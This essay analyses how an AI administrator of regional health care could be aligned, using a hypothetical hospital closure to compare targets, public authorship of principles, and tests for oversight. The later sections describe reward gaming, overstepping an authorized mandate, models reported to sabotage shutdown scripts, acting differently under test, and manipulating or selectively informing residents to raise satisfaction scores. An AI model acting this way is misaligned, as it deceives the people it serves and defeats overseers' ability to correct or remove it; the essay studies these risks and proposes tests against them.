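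A human right to health care does not set a maximum wait. But a resident behind the veil would know that she had a 4% chance of being one of the 8,000. She might accept a somewhat longer wait in return for better care elsewhere, but she would probably want a limit on how long anyone could wait, and a rule that people made worse off by a saving receive some of it. If an ambulance station near the villages would cost $3 million a year and cut the extra wait from 12 minutes to 3, the administrator would close the hospital, open the station and still have $37 million.

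In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reach a similar position by criticizing current training methods. They treat preferences as evidence of what people value, and argue that each AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and have been negotiated by the people it affects. They mostly discuss personal assistants, but their view implies that an AI administrator must justify the closure to the villagers on grounds they could not reasonably reject.

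People may fail to agree on such standards, or agree only on vague words. Gabriel cites a review that found 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI converged on terms such as justice and transparency but differed on what these meant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow norms people would agree on if they negotiated, and that disagreement often does little harm because each side can run its own AI system. Neither point helps much with the hospital, because somebody would have to guess what people would agree on, and the region cannot keep the hospital open for the villagers and close it for everyone else.

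*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a way to make people's values more specific. A chatbot interviews participants about a particular situation and records what each pays attention to when choosing what to do. Participants then judge which of two recorded values is wiser in that situation, and their judgments are used to link the values into a "moral graph". In a trial with 500 Americans on three divisive questions, 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if others had not judged their own value the wisest. On abortion, the values of women who had sought advice about having an abortion tended to rank near the top of the graph, although nobody had named these women as experts.

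This method might also work for people who have waited for ambulances. A woman who once waited with her father might say she cared most about whether anyone nearby could help him breathe, and residents who had only considered average waits might find her view wiser than their own. That could lead the region to train volunteers in every village. But the graph would not show how much money each minute saved is worth. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that their method is not the best one when one side can win only if the other loses.

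The four targets differ more over what the administrator owes the 8,000 than over the hospital. It would owe them nothing if it followed the poll, or if it served the region's total interest and the screening saved more lives than were lost to the longer waits. Better-informed residents might or might not pay for the ambulance station. Only an agreed principle would oblige the administrator to open it whatever the majority thought. Principles therefore seem the best target, and as Gabriel points out, they leave room for the others. The administrator could follow preferences and interests within the limits that the principles set.

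### What the villagers' fear should count for

The villagers' fear is partly based on local knowledge. They may know, for example, that the road floods, so an average of 12 extra minutes includes nights when the wait would be an hour longer. The administrator should find out exactly what they are afraid of before it decides.

Fear is also a harm, even if nobody dies. A man with a heart condition may stop walking alone, and a pregnant woman may spend her last month at her sister's flat in town. The administrator should count these losses against the $40 million. It should not add the deaths that people fear, because it has already counted those.

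But fear should not give the villagers a veto, because it can be mistaken. If the hospital cannot treat strokes, ambulances may already take stroke patients elsewhere, so those patients would lose nothing if it closed. The administrator would then have to explain this honestly, and perhaps arrange a meeting with the ambulance crews, but it would not have to keep the hospital open. If it gave people more influence the more frightened they were, it would also reward anyone who frightened them. The fear is a good reason to open the ambulance station, and to open it several months before the hospital closes so that people can see whether it works. If no station could shorten the waits, the fear and the danger together might be a reason to keep the hospital.

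### Who writes the principles

If the principles are to be acceptable to the public, the public needs to help write them. AI companies have made some attempts at this for chatbots. In Anthropic's 2023 exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for an AI and voted on one another's proposals. The website they used favours statements that opposing groups both support. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, reports that a model trained on the results was less biased on nine social dimensions than one trained on the company's own principles, and equally good at language and mathematics. Anthropic later used one principle from the exercise, about respecting the rights of disabled people, for its public models.

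Klingefjord and colleagues complain that some of the statements that won support, such as "always do the right thing" and "be fun", are too vague to guide a model. Participants also split over whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights, so the final list, which was meant to reflect common ground, included neither view. A chatbot can do without guidance on that question, but it is the guidance an administrator would most need when making a decision such as closing a hospital.

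In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should answer contested questions. It compared their judgments with its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. It then made some changes to the spec and postponed or rejected others. Anthropic's staff wrote Claude's constitution, a much longer document published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. The constitution gives Anthropic's official processes the final say when the parties who instruct Claude disagree about safety.

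The companies kept final authority in all these cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that any company able to build a powerful AI has an incentive to make it serve everyone impartially, and expect its creators' values to dominate.

Researchers can already test whether participants in such an exercise resemble the population and whether their principles change a model's behaviour. A better test of the public's authorship is whether it could adopt a principle the company opposed and make the company train the model on it. No AI company has agreed to give the public that power, but a legislature could require it without any advance in engineering.

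### Protecting minorities and hearing people who stay silent

Even if the public wrote the principles, it could write them at the villagers' expense. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that those most exposed to a harm should sometimes have extra weight or a veto. In their example, most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the owners of those stories could have the right to refuse. They add that the people most affected by a harm often know the most about it.

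Giving the villagers a veto over the closure would keep the hospital open whatever it cost, and people near every other hospital could claim the same veto. It would be better to protect people against a particular loss, for example with a rule that no saving may push anyone's expected wait above 20 minutes. This would protect the villagers from the worst outcome without giving them control of the region's budget. A ministry can test this kind of protection today by running the system on past and invented decisions and recording who loses, how often and how much, at least among the groups in its records.

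Some of the 8,000 will never write to the administrator. An 85-year-old widow with no internet connection may assume that nobody wants her opinion, and a system that learns from complaints could treat her silence as consent. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that research on AI representatives should also include people who do not use online survey platforms.

The ministry could interview people in a random sample of homes, withhold their answers from the system, and compare them with what the system had concluded about the same people. If its conclusions were much less accurate for those who had never contacted it, the system would need to seek them out. This test would be expensive but would require no new technology.

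### Reasons that bind, and principles that expire

No set of principles covers every case. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who start from statutes and earlier decisions and turn to broader values when the statutes and decisions support more than one answer. Judges then give reasons, which guide later decisions. Suppose floods close the bridge to the villages for three weeks every spring. The administrator would have to decide whether an "expected wait" of 20 minutes means the average over the year or the wait on a particular day. If it published its answer and its reasons, people in a valley that snow cuts off every winter could demand the same treatment.

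Klingefjord and colleagues want people to be able to trace a model's answer back to the values behind it and to the process that produced those values. They criticize short written constitutions because several principles may apply to one answer, and nobody can tell which one the model used.

Researchers could test whether people can contest an administrator's reasons by planting mistakes in trial decisions, such as a wrong distance between a village and the ambulance station. They would then check whether residents who read the reasons found the mistakes, and whether the system changed its decision when they did. The system would also have to keep its decision when residents objected to something correct, since one that gave way to every complaint could otherwise pass.

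The principles also have to change when the public's values do. Yudkowsky criticized proposals to give an AI a short, permanent list of moral rules because they provided no way to fix the rules if the designers had chosen badly. He pointed out that racial segregation on buses had seemed normal to many people within living memory, and that later generations might be equally shocked by something people accept today. A parliament could make the administrator's principles expire after five years unless people renewed them. If they expired, human officials would take over temporarily.

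Engineers can partly test this today by changing one principle, retraining the model, and checking that the change affects the decisions the principle governs and no others. They cannot test whether a future system would accept a revision twenty years from now. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to go further and change its rules as soon as it predicted that people would later regret them. This would be dangerous in an administrator, because it would act on its forecast of the public's values instead of the values people actually had, and it might help make the forecast come true.

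### Staying within its mandate, and leaving when told to

An administrator with good principles could still pursue its goals in ways that nobody had authorized. Gabriel describes an AI agent trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game. It went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Similarly, an administrator with a target for average ambulance times might send crews to the nearest patients before the sickest ones. It would overstep its mandate if it also tracked residents' phones without permission in order to place ambulances near them.

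An AI administrator has to keep track of what its office allows it to do. Ceresa and Ceresa imagine a student, a teacher and a principal who each ask an AI system about the same fight at school. They worry that a general assistant, trained to help whoever is asking, could fail to distinguish the three roles and treat the school's rules as optional advice. The example is hypothetical, but an AI health administrator would face the same problem whenever a patient, a doctor and a minister asked it for different things.

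In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Companies can therefore detect some of these failures before release, but rare ones are much harder to find. A system that oversteps once in 10,000 decisions has about a 90% chance of completing a test of 1,000 decisions without a failure. In office, it would overstep about 100 times in every million decisions. A test is also less informative if the system can tell it is being tested.

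Removability is easier to test, at least in part. Once a year, the region could switch the administrator off for a week while people ran the ambulances and approved the spending. The drill would show whether they could manage without it and keep them in practice. It would not prove that the system would allow its permanent removal. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some OpenAI models had sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their tasks. A more capable system might cooperate with every drill and resist only when the decision was final.

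Dismissing the administrator would also not undo everything it had done. Once the hospital has closed and its nurses have found other work, a new administrator cannot simply reopen it. The mandate should therefore require human approval for decisions that are hard to reverse, no matter how reliable the system has been with decisions that are easier to reverse.

### Not shaping the values it serves

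Suppose the hospital has closed and engineers reward the administrator for raising the villagers' satisfaction, measured on a scale from 0 to 10. The administrator can raise it by improving the service or by changing what the villagers think.

| What the administrator does | Yearly cost | Satisfaction judged by villagers' earlier views | Satisfaction judged by their later views |
|---|---|---|---|
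| Nothing | $0 | 3 | 3 |
| Opens an ambulance station | $3 million | 7 | 7 |
| Tells villagers that the hospital could not treat most emergencies, which is false | $100,000 | 3 | 7 |
| Tells villagers that the hospital could not treat most emergencies, which is true | $100,000 | 3 | 7 |

If the engineers use the villagers' later views, the system will choose the message, whether or not it is true, because it costs less than the station and works just as well. If they use the earlier views, the system will open the station instead, even if villagers who had learned the truth would no longer want one. An honest message and a false one produce the same numbers, so no rule based on these numbers alone can distinguish teaching from manipulation.

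*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) studies this problem mathematically. It shows that because common training methods assume people's preferences stay the same, they can reward a system for influencing people in ways they would not want. It also compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and finds that each either permits harmful influence or makes the system too cautious to be of much use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who include Carroll, conclude that designers need a way to separate legitimate changes of mind from illegitimate ones, and that it is not obvious how to do this.

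A ban on lying would rule out the false message in the table. But an administrator could also mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention. It might tell the villagers about every patient the old hospital had failed but none of those it had saved.

AI systems are already good at changing minds. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An earlier study of almost 77,000 British adults, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A conversation about a donation is short, and the effects of persuasion might fade or add up over years under one administrator.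 But that administrator would keep talking to the same people, and would know far more about them than a canvasser does.

In the study by Anthis and colleagues, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that somebody might manipulate a system of AI representatives. Participants' spending priorities changed during the discussions, which could be a sign of manipulation, but they may just have learned something.

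It would be unreasonable to demand that an administrator have no influence on what people want, since every government has some. Bans on smoking in restaurants, for example, became more popular once people had lived with them. An administrator could also change the villagers' values without trying to persuade them. If the hospital closed, young families might move away, those who stayed might come to expect less, and a poll ten years later might find that hardly anyone wanted a hospital. But the administrator must not choose a policy because it will make people easier to satisfy.

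The region could reduce this danger by having an independent office tell residents about the closure and survey their opinions. Engineers could also have the administrator judge its plans by what people would have thought without its influence, but it would have to estimate this, and nobody could confirm the estimate.

Researchers can already test for some kinds of influence on public opinion. For a year, the administrator would communicate with a random half of the villages, while an independent office gave the other half the same facts. If opinion moved towards whatever was cheapest to provide only in the administrator's villages, that would be good evidence that the system was shaping the views it was meant to serve. The test would not work if the same system also wrote the local news, taught in the schools and answered everybody's questions, because it would then influence both groups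 of villages.
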